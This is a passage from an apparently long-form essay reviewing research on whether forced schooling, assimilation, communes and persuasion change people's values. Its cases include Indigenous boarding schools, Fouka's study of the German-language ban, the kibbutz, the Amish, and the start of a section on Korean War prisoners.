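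Those Americans lived under the same institutions throughout, and four years is a short time. East Germans of all ages changed their views noticeably between 1997 and 2002, when their surroundings had recently been transformed. Adults seem to keep their attitudes mainly when their circumstances don't require new ones. If so, attitudes normally change as slowly as they did after 2002, and the faster change before then was an exception.

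### Did the Soviets fail?

Communist governments failed to produce people who put society before themselves. The closest thing to a behavioral test is a set of experiments by Ockenfels and Weimann, which Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln describe. In an anonymous game played once among three people, East Germans showed less solidarity with the other players than West Germans did. Yet East Germans were much more likely to say that the state should look after the weak. They may have learned that helping strangers was the government's responsibility, which is nearly the reverse of what the New Soviet Man was supposed to believe. A laboratory game with small stakes is weak evidence about character, but this one gives no sign that communism made people more selfless.

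Indoctrination did change people. In East Germany, it shifted what a sixth of the population expected of the state, and the shift outlasted the regime by decades. Nazi schooling deepened a hatred that was already present in many districts. In both cases, people learned attitudes that demanded little of them and fit either their daily experience or their neighbors' views. Self-denial was much harder, and Soviet citizens learned the opposite from daily life, where connections helped a family get medicine or a better apartment.

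The surveys therefore cannot show whether the program failed because of human nature or because of the example adults set. Communities where the adults lived by what they taught are a better test.

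## Forced assimilation and migration

Soviet children could compare what their teachers told them with what they saw at home and in the street. Governments in Canada and the United States tried to prevent that comparison by taking Indigenous children from their parents and raising them in boarding schools. The descendants of migrants also grew up in a culture that was new to their families, but most of those families had chosen to move, and the children went home after school. Comparing the Indigenous children with the descendants of migrants gives some idea of what force adds to cultural change and how it can backfire.

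### Boarding schools for Indigenous children

Officials stated the purpose openly. According to *They Came for the Children*, a history by Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the minister Hector Langevin told the House of Commons that to educate the children properly, "we must separate them from their families." Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the Carlisle Indian School in Pennsylvania, told a conference in 1892: "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man."

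*The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (Feir, 2013) reports that about 150,000 children attended Canada's 139 residential schools. From 1920, the law required Indigenous children aged seven to fifteen to attend whichever school an official chose. Truancy officers could take them by force, and parents who resisted risked fines or prison. Churches ran the schools until 1969. Staff allowed only English, and some punished children who spoke their own language by beating them hard enough to leave permanent scars or sticking needles into their tongues. The schools became notorious for physical and sexual abuse, and thousands of children died in them. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada called the policy "cultural genocide".

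The US government's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (Newland, 2024) listed 417 federal boarding schools and confirmed that at least 973 children died while attending them between 1819 and 1969. Investigators reviewed about 103 million pages of records, according to Anchorage Daily News' *At least 31 Alaska Native children died in federal boarding schools* (2024), but the government acknowledges that the true number of deaths is higher.

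*Coercive Assimilation Policy and Ethnic Identification Across Generations* (Maruthiah, 2024) describes how American officials separated Native American children from their families in increasing degrees. They first opened day schools, but decided that children learned too little of the new culture if they went home every evening. Boarding schools on or near the reservations then kept children for nine months a year, but officials complained that pupils "relapsed" during vacations. From 1879, the government therefore opened schools far from the reservations, where children typically stayed for three to five years without a break. These schools mixed children from different tribes so that they would have to speak English to each other, and placed some children with white families for up to a year.

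### What pupils lost and what they kept

Feir used a 1991 survey of Aboriginal people in western Canada to study the schools' long-term effects. Former pupils were more likely than others to speak an Aboriginal language at home and take part in traditional activities. This doesn't show that the schools preserved Indigenous culture, because former pupils were also about ten years older on average, and officials had tended to pick children from more traditional families.

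To get around this, Feir used a disagreement between the government and the Catholic Church. The government began moving children out of residential schools after 1945. The Church resisted more strongly where it had few other ways of reaching Indigenous families, so children there kept attending longer. Feir predicted attendance from the number of Catholics near each community in 1941, combined with the national decline in enrollment. The method assumes that the number of nearby Catholics had no other connection with how outcomes changed from one age group to the next.

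| Outcome in adulthood | Estimated effect of attending a residential school |
|---|---|
| Graduating, among those who reached high school | 17% more likely |
| Having a job | About 15% more likely |
| Relying on government payments | 16% less likely |
| Living outside Aboriginal communities | 16% more likely |
| Taking part in traditional activities | 10% less likely |
| Speaking an Aboriginal language at home | 8% less likely |

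These effects are large, given that fewer than 20% of people in the sample spoke an Aboriginal language at home. The published version, *The long-term effects of forcible assimilation policy* (2016), also reports substantial effects on culture and economic life. At the most abusive schools, however, pupils appear to have lost cultural ties without gaining economically.

The comparison is mainly with children who went to other schools, many of them run by the same churches, so it does not show what would have happened if officials had left the children alone. The survey also left out homeless people and prisoners, who may have included some of those the schools harmed most.

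None of these outcomes shows that pupils adopted the values their teachers wanted to give them. Losing a language does not give someone new values. A woman who speaks only English can still put her duties to relatives above her career, or think that land should belong to a community. A language is also unusually easy to destroy, because children cannot learn one that nobody speaks to them. Feir did not measure religious belief, although conversion was the missionaries' main purpose.

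Maruthiah's study of the distant American schools covers two generations. It matched Native Americans in the 1910 census to their reservations and worked out when each reservation first sent children to one of these schools. Men who were already over 20 then were too old to go, so the study compares them with younger men from the same reservation.

The younger men had moved towards white American culture. Those who had been youngest when recruitment began were over 15 percentage points more likely to speak English. The men of school age were also more likely to have white wives and to give their sons Western names, and census takers more often recorded them as white in 1920. They were no more likely to have jobs, and their occupations paid no better. (Feir found economic gains in Canada, but for people who went to school decades later.)

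The effect on English seems large compared with the effect on attendance. Among reservations that sent children to the four schools with usable records, being young enough to go raised the chance of attending one of them by only about 5 percentage points, even for the youngest. Some men must have attended schools whose records are missing, and others may have picked up English from returning pupils. Something else may also have been changing on those reservations at the same time.

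In the next generation, the cultural effects reversed. By 1940, the sons of men who had been young enough to attend were more likely to live in rural areas than the sons of older men. They were less likely to have white wives, and census takers were less likely to record them as white. The reversal was stronger on reservations with a single tribe, where a community could organize resistance more easily.

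Maruthiah suggests that the schools strengthened the identity they were supposed to erase, and that fathers passed this stronger identity on to their sons. Former pupils were more likely to join the Society of American Indians, the first civil rights organization run by Native Americans, and at least ten of the eighteen people on its first committee had attended distant boarding schools. But only about one in a thousand men in the main sample were members, and the results for sons come from only about 1,550 men on 20 reservations. A census taker's judgment that someone looked or lived like a white person is also an indirect measure of identity, and an even less direct measure of values.

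The languages did not recover in the same way. The economist Matthew Gregg found that reservations that had sent a larger share of their pupils to distant schools had more people who spoke only English many decades later, according to the abstract of his study in Marginal Revolution's *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools* (2017). These reservations also had higher incomes and high school graduation rates. People can evidently lose a language for good while their attachment to their group survives or grows.

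### The ban on German in American schools

Germans were among the most accepted immigrants in the United States before the First World War, and many sent their children to church schools that taught in German. After the country entered the war, a number of states restricted foreign languages in schools. Ohio and Indiana specifically banned German from elementary classes in 1919, including those in private schools. The Supreme Court struck down such restrictions on private schools in 1923.

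*Backlash* (Fouka, 2016) follows men born in America to German parents and living in 1920 near the borders that Ohio and Indiana, which had a ban, share with Michigan and Kentucky, which did not. Like the study of China's textbooks, it compares age groups. Fouka measured how much younger men, who had been of school age during the ban, differed from older men, and compared that difference between the states with and without a ban. Of about 31,000 men, Fouka could trace 14,593 in later censuses.

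If the ban had worked, the men who went to school under it should have been more American in their choices as adults. The estimates point the other way:

- They gave their children more German names. The average change was like switching from Andrew to Fritz, or from Ted to Adelbert.
- They were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their own ethnic group.
- They were about 7 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. The average rate among younger men was 13%.

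The result for names is the most convincing. Older men in the two groups of states had chosen similar names, and a check that reassigned the bans at random many times supported the finding. The marriage result did not pass this check, and it pointed in the opposite direction before Fouka controlled for the number of possible German partners. The volunteering result did pass, but relatively few soldiers in the records could be matched to German parents. The bans had no clear effect on volunteering among Italian Americans, who had no comparable network of schools to lose, and this supports the volunteering result. *Backlash* (Fouka, 2020), the published article, reports all three effects in the same direction.

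Fouka attributes the backlash to parents who cared about German culture and made up for the ban by teaching more of it at home, and suggests that churches may have done the same through sermons and Sunday schools. Men with only one German parent did not choose more German names. The backlash in names was stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches were especially committed to teaching in German. Lower-quality schooling is an unlikely cause, since the men affected by the ban stayed in school slightly longer.

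Adults had responded differently to hostility during the war. *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination* (Fouka, 2019) found that German immigrants took more American names and applied for citizenship in greater numbers, especially in states where anti-German feeling was stronger. These responses were public and could protect a family, so they may have been compliance. The name a father chose for his son in the 1930s, long after the danger had passed, is better evidence of what he valued.

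A news item from SIOE, a society for institutional economics, describes research finding that English-only school laws had, on average, almost no effect on whether immigrant children became literate or fluent in English, stayed in school or served in the Second World War. The children were already becoming American quite quickly without the laws. An average across all groups could hide a backlash among Germans, who had the most to lose.

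Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, lists further cases. Schooling succeeded in making France's population more uniform in the nineteenth century, whereas efforts to make Polish speakers in Prussia German and to secularize education in Turkey provoked resistance. In Catalonia, people taught in Catalan after the Franco dictatorship identified more strongly with the region and voted more often for its nationalist parties. The policy restored a language many families already spoke, so parents had little reason to work against it. Fouka concludes that such policies are more likely to succeed if pupils can realistically meet the goal and gain a lot by doing so, and if the state enforces the rules strictly.

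### The camps in Xinjiang

China has attempted something similar with adults. From about 2017, authorities in the northwestern region of Xinjiang detained Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups in what they called vocational education and training centers. Researchers outside China have often estimated that around a million or more people were detained. Officials said the centers were meant to counter extremism, and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated.

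The UN human rights office interviewed former detainees for an assessment it published in 2022. They described political lessons and patriotic songs, and said guards had forbidden them to pray or speak their own languages. The office concluded that the detentions were arbitrary and might amount to crimes against humanity.

This is good evidence about how the authorities treated people, but it cannot show what the detainees came to value. People still in Xinjiang live under heavy surveillance and have reason to fear being detained again, so they might praise the government even if they had not changed their minds. Those who have spoken freely did so abroad, and people who leave and agree to talk are unlikely to be typical.

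### Which attitudes migrants' descendants keep

The best evidence on voluntary migrants covers four generations. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, used surveys of Americans from 1978 to 2014 to compare 24 attitudes among people whose families had come from Britain, Ireland, Germany, Italy, Poland, Scandinavia or Mexico. No survey had followed the same families for that long, so the researchers used separate groups of people to stand in for successive generations. The first group is immigrants born around the start of the twentieth century. The second is people born about 25 years later to immigrant parents, and so on, up to a fourth generation born after 1966.

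For each attitude, they measured how far the immigrants from each country were from the American norm, which they defined as the average among fourth-generation Americans of European descent. They then counted how often later generations had closed at least half of that gap.

| Attitudes | Gap at least halved by the second generation | Gap at least halved by the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful | 33% | 81% |
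| Family and children | 43% | 67% |
| Gender roles | 43% | 64% |
| Abortion | About the same as by the fourth | 57% |
| Whether work or luck brings success | About the same as by the fourth | 57% |
| Sexual behavior | About the same as by the fourth | 43% |
| Politics and the role of government | About the same as by the fourth | 43% |

Most religious attitudes also changed slowly, with the gap at least halved for 57% of the countries of origin. The speed of change could vary a good deal between questions in the same group. Views on divorce law converged faster than any others in the survey. Descendants moved towards the American view of working mothers faster than towards the American view of women in politics.

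Studies that stop at the children of immigrants can therefore be misleading. Only one of the seven groups had halved its gap in trust by the second generation, but five had by the fourth. The other two, the descendants of Italians and Mexicans, still trusted other people considerably less than the norm.

The attitudes that converged most, about whether most people are fair or can be trusted, are beliefs about how others behave and hardly count as values by the definition used here. A Sicilian immigrant's great-granddaughter might trust strangers more than her ancestors did because the strangers she meets are more reliable, even if she cares about the same things. Views on sex, abortion and what the government owes the poor are closer to values, and they changed less. The survey had no question about the importance of serving others, so it provides little evidence about whether selflessness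 spreads this way.

The percentages are also rough, since the difference between 43% and 57% for a single attitude is one country of origin. In an earlier version of the study, by Giavazzi, Schiantarelli and Petkov, attitudes to redistribution, premarital sex and children's independence were among those that converge quickly, but in the 2019 version all three are among the slower ones. In both versions, attitudes to cooperation converge and general political orientation mostly persists.

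### Choice, force and surroundings

Giavazzi and colleagues explain the differences with a model of a child deciding whether to adopt the majority's attitude. Let *q* be the chance that a person the child meets belongs to the minority, and *V* the value of a meeting between two people who share an attitude. A child who keeps the family's attitude loses a fraction *a* of that value when meeting someone from the majority. A child who switches loses a fraction *b* when meeting someone from the minority. The gain from switching is:

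(1 − *q*)*aV* − *qbV*

The child switches if this is larger than the loss from giving up the family's attitude. That loss rises with the effort parents have put into teaching the attitude. Suppose *V* is 10, *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.2 and the loss is 2.

| Situation | Gain from switching | Cost | Does the child switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten people the child meets belongs to the minority | 3.4 | 2 | Yes |
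| Four in ten do | 1.6 | 2 | No |
| One in ten do, but a ban has provoked the parents into teaching more | 3.4 | 4 | No |
| Nine in ten do, as for a pupil who returns to a reservation | −1.4 | 2 | No |

These invented numbers illustrate why trust might converge faster than views on abortion. Trust is useful in daily dealings with strangers. Few employers or shopkeepers care what someone thinks about abortion, but parents may care a great deal. The numbers also suggest why pupils from the distant American schools had little reason to keep what they had learned. Most went back to reservations, where there was little demand for the trades they had been taught.

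The German case does not fit one of the model's predictions, that parents make more effort when their group is larger because their children will then meet more people who share the family's attitude. Fouka found a stronger backlash in children's names where Germans were a smaller share of the population, and suggests that parents there tried harder because they could not rely on neighbors to pass on the culture.

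Migrants also differ from boarding school pupils in that they were partly self-selected. People who disliked what they had heard of America could stay home, and those who disliked living there could often go back. The families who stayed were probably more willing than most to change, which would make convergence look easier than it would be for people picked at random. The survey of descendants has a second selection problem, because people named the ancestry they felt closest to. If the most assimilated great-grandchildren of Polish immigrants no longer think of themselves as Polish, the survey will make Polish attitudes look more persistent than they are. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

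Most of the European families could also gain their neighbors' acceptance as ordinary white Americans within a generation or two, but few Indigenous pupils could, however completely they adopted their teachers' manners.

One comparison within Canada comes closer to separating the effect of force from the effect of surroundings. As the residential schools closed, some Indigenous children who lived too far from a high school boarded with white families and went to public schools. Like pupils at residential schools, they had left home, but they lived among people of the majority culture rather than mainly with other Indigenous children. Feir found that the children in white homes and schools were, if anything, more assimilated as adults, both culturally and economically, although the residential schools had tried much harder to stamp out Indigenous culture. Feir concludes that people take up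 a culture more from those they live among than from those who force it on them. Boyd and Richerson's account of conformist learning would predict the same.

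## Ethnographies of planned communities and arranged customs

If people learn their culture mainly from the people around them, a community whose adults all follow the same rules should be able to raise children to live by almost any rules it chooses. Founders of communes have often believed this. Anthropologists can test it by looking for rules that every known society shares, and by studying what happened when a community asked people to live against a common inclination.

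### Rules found everywhere

In 1991, the anthropologist Donald Brown published a book listing traits shared by all known peoples. Brown (2017), in *Human Universals (1991)*, recalls taking up the subject partly because he lost a bet with a colleague who believed in universal sex differences in sexual behavior. The book's best-known chapter describes an imaginary "Universal People", who do whatever all real peoples do. They tell myths, make tools, live in families and return favors, but they also lie, take revenge and prefer their own group.

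Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, gives three reasons why a trait might be universal. It may be an old, useful invention that people carried everywhere, such as cooking. It may reflect a fact about the world, as words for relatives reflect who gave birth to whom. Or it may come from the human mind, and only then would it tell us much about what a school or commune cannot change.

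Brown also warns that nobody can examine every society and that most of the sampling has not been rigorous. The 1991 list counted the Oedipus complex as universal, which Brown would now rethink. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, say the book gives no data for its moral universals, and they treat those universals as hypotheses.

Curry and colleagues think morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they predicted that seven kinds of cooperative behavior would count as good in every society. To test this, they took 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies, chosen to represent all parts of the world, and extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Coders then recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad.

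| Behavior | Paragraphs presenting it as good | Societies with at least one such paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% |
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Returning favors and injuries | 151 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 17 | 15% |

Only one of the 962 judgments was negative, and it came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of anyone. The figure for fairness is low partly because a strict definition left out ordinary sharing. Societies with longer records also tended to show more of the seven rules, so many of the gaps are probably rules that ethnographers didn't write down.

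Biased reading by the coders is an obvious worry, but it probably doesn't explain the lopsided result. Two authors read all the paragraphs first and picked out 1,426 as relevant. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read only that selection. Agreement was moderate overall and poor for fairness until the three discussed their differences and settled them all. But they had disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, never about whether it expressed approval or disapproval.

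The wording of the scheme may explain some of it. The mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. "Theft" already implies blame in English, so an ethnographer would be less likely to use it for taking things that the people being studied think anyone may take.

A later automated study has a similar weakness. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, counted moral words in records of 256 societies and again found most of the seven values in most of the societies. They built the word lists themselves, with help from five colleagues who already knew the theory. The method also produced many false positives. In one test it flagged 579 paragraphs as about family values, when human coders had found only 138.

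Alfano and colleagues looked for exceptions. Pashtun adults, according to one ethnographer, encourage children to steal from other houses and from each other, as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases one cooperative value is competing with another. That explanation fits the Pashtun, who admire the thief's daring, but the !Kung seem simply not to care about bravery in battle.

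Even if the seven rules are universal, societies may differ in how strongly they hold each rule and which they put first when rules conflict. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a society had each rule, but their impression was that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. Reformers mostly want to change that order, as the Soviet state did when it asked people to put society first.

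Commenting on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked about utilitarians who deny any special duty to kin and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers, and that new moralities of this kind may fail because they are not stable ways of cooperating. Communes that rejected family ties, private property or rank offer a way to test that suggestion.

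### Marriages between people raised together

Until the mid-twentieth century, many Chinese families adopted a baby girl and raised her as a wife for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf calls this "minor marriage", as opposed to "major marriage", in which the couple usually met on their wedding day. When Wolf began fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half of the women over thirty had entered minor marriages. He reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages from detailed household registers that the Japanese colonial police began keeping in 1905.

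In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, Wolf reports that women adopted at an early age had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also asked relatives and neighbors about the affairs of 551 women. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had an affair.

Wolf takes this as support for the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck, who argued in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood feel no sexual attraction to each other later. Evolution could have favored this response because it discourages brothers and sisters from having children together. Girls adopted at older ages had more children, as we would expect if Westermarck was right.

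| Wife's age when adopted | Births per 1,000 years of marriage |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 |
| 3 | 229 |
| 6 | 235 |
| 9 | 266 |
| 12 | 274 |

At these rates, a woman married from age 20 to 45 would have 4.6 children if her husband's family had adopted her as a baby, and 6.7 if they had adopted her at nine.

Critics have offered other explanations. Minor marriages were cheaper and carried less prestige. Adopted girls may also have suffered from losing their mothers, or from being treated worse than the son, and come to resent him. Low prestige cannot easily explain the pattern in the table, because every marriage in it was a minor one. Bad treatment might explain the pattern, because girls adopted as babies endured it for longer.

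Wolf also compared girls adopted before their first birthday by the age of the boy when they arrived. Their birth rate was between 179 and 212 if he was under eight, and 238 if he was eight. A boy of eight was already at school and would not have grown up playing with the baby. Resentment of the adoptive family doesn't obviously predict that difference, although the figures for boys older than eight are few and erratic.

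Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, object that births and divorces measure desire only indirectly, and that reduced attraction is not the same as aversion. They also discuss a study of a Lebanese village where couples in which the man had married a cousin on his father's side, often a childhood playmate, had 23% fewer children and four times the divorce rate of other couples. Their close kinship might itself have reduced the number of births.

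Sexual attraction is closer to the innate reward system and is not a value in Schwartz's sense. Minor marriage therefore shows a limit on what parents can make a child desire, but it is weaker evidence about what they can make a child believe in. The parents did secure what Kelman calls compliance, since most of the couples married as planned, stayed together and had several children.

The same custom also suggests caution in guessing where such limits lie. A woman who had borne a son and then a daughter commonly gave her daughter away and nursed her son's future wife instead. *Mother and Child Disunion*, in Science News, describes how Wolf's research came to challenge the idea of innate maternal feeling, though Wolf had not set out to question it. Someone guessing in advance would probably have expected the mothers to refuse and the son and his future wife to grow fond of each other.

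Researchers have made a similar claim about the kibbutz, an Israeli commune where children grew up in small groups of the same age. No rule forbade members of the same group from marrying. But the anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised on kibbutzim and found none between members of the same group, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*.

But marriage records don't show what people felt. When Shor and Simchai interviewed adults who had grown up this way, many recalled being attracted to someone in their group, and very few described aversion. Shor and Simchai suggest that people in small, close groups they didn't choose to join avoid romances within the group because a couple would threaten its unity. Other research on kibbutz peers supports Westermarck, since those who had lived together longer reported stronger aversion. Some critics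 read the interviews as evidence for Westermarck too, a reading Shor and Simchai (2012) reject. *Beyond Westermarck* argues that neither the kibbutz nor Taiwan provides a genuine test. Taiwan is the better case, because couples there showed reluctance even though their parents insisted on the match.

### What the kibbutz kept and gave up

The first kibbutz dates from 1910, and a century later about 120,000 people lived in 268 kibbutzim. The founders wanted to abolish private property, the family as an economic unit and separate work for men and women. Members received equal shares whatever job they did. Babies and children slept in children's houses, cared for by nurses, and saw their parents for a few hours a day.

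Unlike many Soviet adults, the kibbutz founders lived by what they taught. But they were volunteers, so their enthusiasm shows little about human nature in general. Their children are better evidence because they did not choose the kibbutz.

The anthropologist Melford Spiro studied one kibbutz in 1951 and described its young people in *Children of the Kibbutz* (1958). Small children fought over toys and insisted that things were theirs, although nobody around them owned much. Older children had mostly given this up. Spiro concluded that children begin with a strong wish to own things and that the kibbutz gradually weaned them from it. Upbringing succeeded here, at least while the children lived where sharing was normal.

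Spiro returned in 1975 and reported a different result in *Gender and Culture* (1979). Women of the founding generation had tried to work beside men in the fields. Their daughters had moved into child care, teaching, kitchens and laundries, and wanted more time with their own children. Spiro had once thought that culture alone creates such differences, but he concluded that inborn preferences were reemerging.

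The daughters may also have copied what they saw. The founders had opened men's work to women but had hardly ever put men in charge of babies, so every child on the kibbutz grew up with women as caregivers. Farm work also carried more prestige, and fewer farm jobs were open to women once they had children. Two visits to one kibbutz are not enough to separate these causes, but they do show that the kibbutz failed to pass on equality of work.

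The evidence on sleeping arrangements is clearer. Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues reviewed seventy years of research in *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (1994) and concluded that group care by day could suit children well, but that sleeping away from their parents did not. In one comparison of 48 kibbutz infants with similar daytime care, 80% of those who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, against 48% of those who slept in the children's house. By the end of the 1990s, the kibbutzim had given up collective sleeping.

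Equal pay lasted longer, and economists have an explanation for its decline. The economist Ran Abramitzky, in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*, lists three problems with equal shares: talented members can earn more elsewhere, less productive people have a reason to join, and everyone has a reason to slack. Abramitzky (2004), in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, tested the first two by tracking individuals between the 1983 and 1995 Israeli censuses. Members who left a kibbutz for the city tended to be more productive than those who stayed, and people who joined tended to have poorer prospects than those who didn't.

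A financial crisis in the late 1980s then hit some kibbutzim much harder than others. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) found that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. Members who left could not take a share of the kibbutz's wealth with them, so those in richer kibbutzim had more to lose by leaving. More ideological kibbutzim also stayed more equal, which suggests that members' convictions had some effect. By about 2010, roughly seven in ten kibbutzim paid people differently for different jobs. A review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* cautions that the census data cover only a short part of this history.

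The different practices therefore ended for different reasons.

| Practice | What became of it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Children sleeping apart from parents | Abandoned everywhere | Psychological: parents wanted their children at home |
| Equal work for men and women | Faded among the founders' daughters | Disputed: inborn preferences or the founders' own example |
| Equal pay | Abandoned by most, kept longer by richer kibbutzim | Mainly economic |
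| Common ownership and help for needy members | Largely kept | |

Ending collective sleeping cost kibbutzim money, because families needed bigger homes once the children moved in, so financial pressure can't explain the change. It can explain the end of equal pay, since a member might believe in equality as firmly as ever and still vote for unequal pay to stop the best engineers from leaving.

But belief weakened between generations. According to Stanford Magazine, people born on a kibbutz had less ideological zeal and gave more weight to practical considerations than those who had founded or joined one. Experiments by Bradley Ruffle and Richard Sosis suggest that the cooperation members learned had limits. In an anonymous game for money, kibbutz members cooperated more with each other than city residents did, but they were no more generous than anyone else when paired with a city resident.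 They had learned loyalty to the kibbutz movement more than concern for strangers, and loyalty to one's group is one of Curry's seven rules.

### Communes that shrank and communities that grew

Like the kibbutz, the Oneida community in New York State loosened the tie between parents and children. Founded in 1848, it was made up of about 300 Christians who shared their property and treated all adult members as married to one another. They discouraged couples from becoming exclusive and parents from showing special love for their own children. Many of the children they raised grew up without the founders' faith and wanted ordinary marriages. Under pressure from members and outside clergy, the community gave up its marriage system in 1879, and a number of couples soon married. It became a company in 1881.

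The Shakers gave up sex. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. They took in many orphans and other children, so they had the chance to teach a new generation, but most of those children left when they grew up.

Two other Christian groups have grown much larger. The Hutterites hold property in common and live in colonies on the North American plains. About 400 people started the first colonies there in the 1870s, and more than 50,000 of their descendants now live in colonies. The Amish own their farms and businesses privately but restrict technology, dress and schooling. They numbered about 5,000 in 1900 and now number more than 400,000.

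The Hutterites have shared property equally in North America for about 150 years, far longer than most kibbutzim did, so human nature does not rule out common property. But they never tried to abolish the family. Each family lives in its own apartment, and colony life reinforces parents' authority.

Four famous groups are not enough evidence that communities last if they leave marriage and parenthood alone, and the birth rate would produce much of the contrast between them by itself. If each couple has *c* children and a fraction *r* of them stay, each generation is *c*/2 × *r* times as large as the one before. With six children and 85% retention, roughly the Amish figures, that is 3 × 0.85, or 2.55.

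| Children per couple | Share who stay | Growth per generation | 1,000 members after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 | 16,581 |
| 6 | 40% | 1.20 | 1,728 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.90 | 729 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.85 | 614 |

A community with six children per couple can lose up to two-thirds of them without shrinking, while one with two children per couple shrinks even if it raises them as successfully as the Amish do. Growth is therefore poor evidence that a community teaches its values well.

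A celibate group can replace its members only with converts. Suppose it gains 50 converts a year and loses 5% of its members each year to death and departure. It will settle at 1,000 members, because 5% of 1,000 is 50. If recruitment falls to 10 a year, it will shrink towards 200, however devoted its members are. The Shakers faced this problem throughout their history, and recruiting cults face a similar one.

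### Costly rules

Amish and Hutterite rules require members to give up a good deal of money, comfort and freedom. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) examined whether such sacrifices help communities survive. They collected the rules of 83 nineteenth-century American communes, such as limits on food, clothing, possessions and contact with outsiders. They theorized that obeying demanding rules is a signal that lets members trust each other to do their share of the work, because nobody would give up meat, alcohol and private property just to live off the others.

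Religious communes with more rules demanding sacrifice lasted longer, but secular communes with more such rules did not. Religious communes also outlived secular ones even after Sosis and Bressler controlled for the number of these rules. An earlier study by Sosis of 200 communes had similarly found that religious communes lasted longer. The difference remained after controls for the type of movement and the year of founding, according to a caption reproduced in Bownds's *Evolution of Religious Prosociality* (2008).

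The result for secular communes is hard for a pure signaling theory to explain, since giving up meat should be just as hard to fake for a socialist as for a Christian. Sosis and Bressler argue that members will question a rule that rests on practical arguments but may accept a sacred one for good. Longer-lived communes may also simply have had more time to add rules and leave records of them.

Rules that demand sacrifice could also help with teaching. In work on the evolution of costly displays, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that learners are wary of people who merely recommend a belief and more willing to adopt it from people who have made sacrifices for it. A child who sees every adult go without a car has better reason to think they believe in the rule. But kibbutz children also grew up with adults who had given up a great deal, and they were still less zealous than their parents.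 Children may need to see that adults are sincere before they take on a demanding value, but on the kibbutz this was not enough.

### When dissenters leave

Visitors to an Amish settlement meet the people who stayed. The group is more devoted partly because less devoted members have left, so visitors may overestimate the effect of upbringing.

Suppose children's devotion to a community's values averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and their upbringing has no effect on it. When they grow up, the least devoted leave.

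| Share who stay | Average devotion of those who stay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50.0 |
| 85% | 52.7 |
| 50% | 58.0 |
| 20% | 64.0 |

At 20% retention, the remaining members would seem very well taught, even though nobody had taught them anything. At 85% retention, the effect is small. If the Amish differ from their neighbors by much more than a quarter of a standard deviation, departures in one generation cannot be the main reason. Selection can slowly build up over generations if children inherit some of their parents' temperament. With a heritability of 30%, each generation would start only about 0.8 points above the last.

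People also leave for reasons other than disbelief. The people who left the kibbutzim Abramitzky studied were the more productive members, and a gifted engineer may have left while still believing in equality. Such departures would make the remaining members look less able, but not more convinced.

High retention can also include members who comply without believing. Amish children usually leave school after eighth grade, and baptized members who leave may be shunned by their own families. Kibbutz members who left gave up their homes and any claim on what they had helped build. Under those conditions, some people who no longer share a community's values will stay and keep its rules in public. Observers who count them as believers will overestimate how well the teaching worked, as will observers who leave out the dissenters who left.

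A fair test would examine what everyone who grew up in the community, wherever they live now, does when no member is watching. Sosis and Bressler could not do this for communes that had vanished a century earlier, but researchers could do it for people raised on kibbutzim, many of whom now live in cities where nobody expects them to share their pay.

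## Prisoners, cult recruits and others under intense persuasion

Prisoners of war offer something close to that test. Their captors decide what they eat, what they read and whom they talk to, and lose that power on a known date. Researchers can find out what the prisoners believe once they are home.

### American prisoners in Korea

When the Korean War ended in 1953, 4,418 captured Americans came home and 21 refused to. About 2,700 others had died in captivity. The 21 were about one in 200 survivors, and most later left China. But their refusal alarmed Americans, who had also heard captured airmen confess to germ warfare. Americans already had the word "brainwashing" for what seemed to have happened. The journalist Edward Hunter introduced it in 1951 as a translation of a Chinese colloquialism for ridding people of old beliefs, according to the psychologist Margaret Singer in *The process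 of brainwashing*. The Chinese Communist Party's own term was "thought reform".

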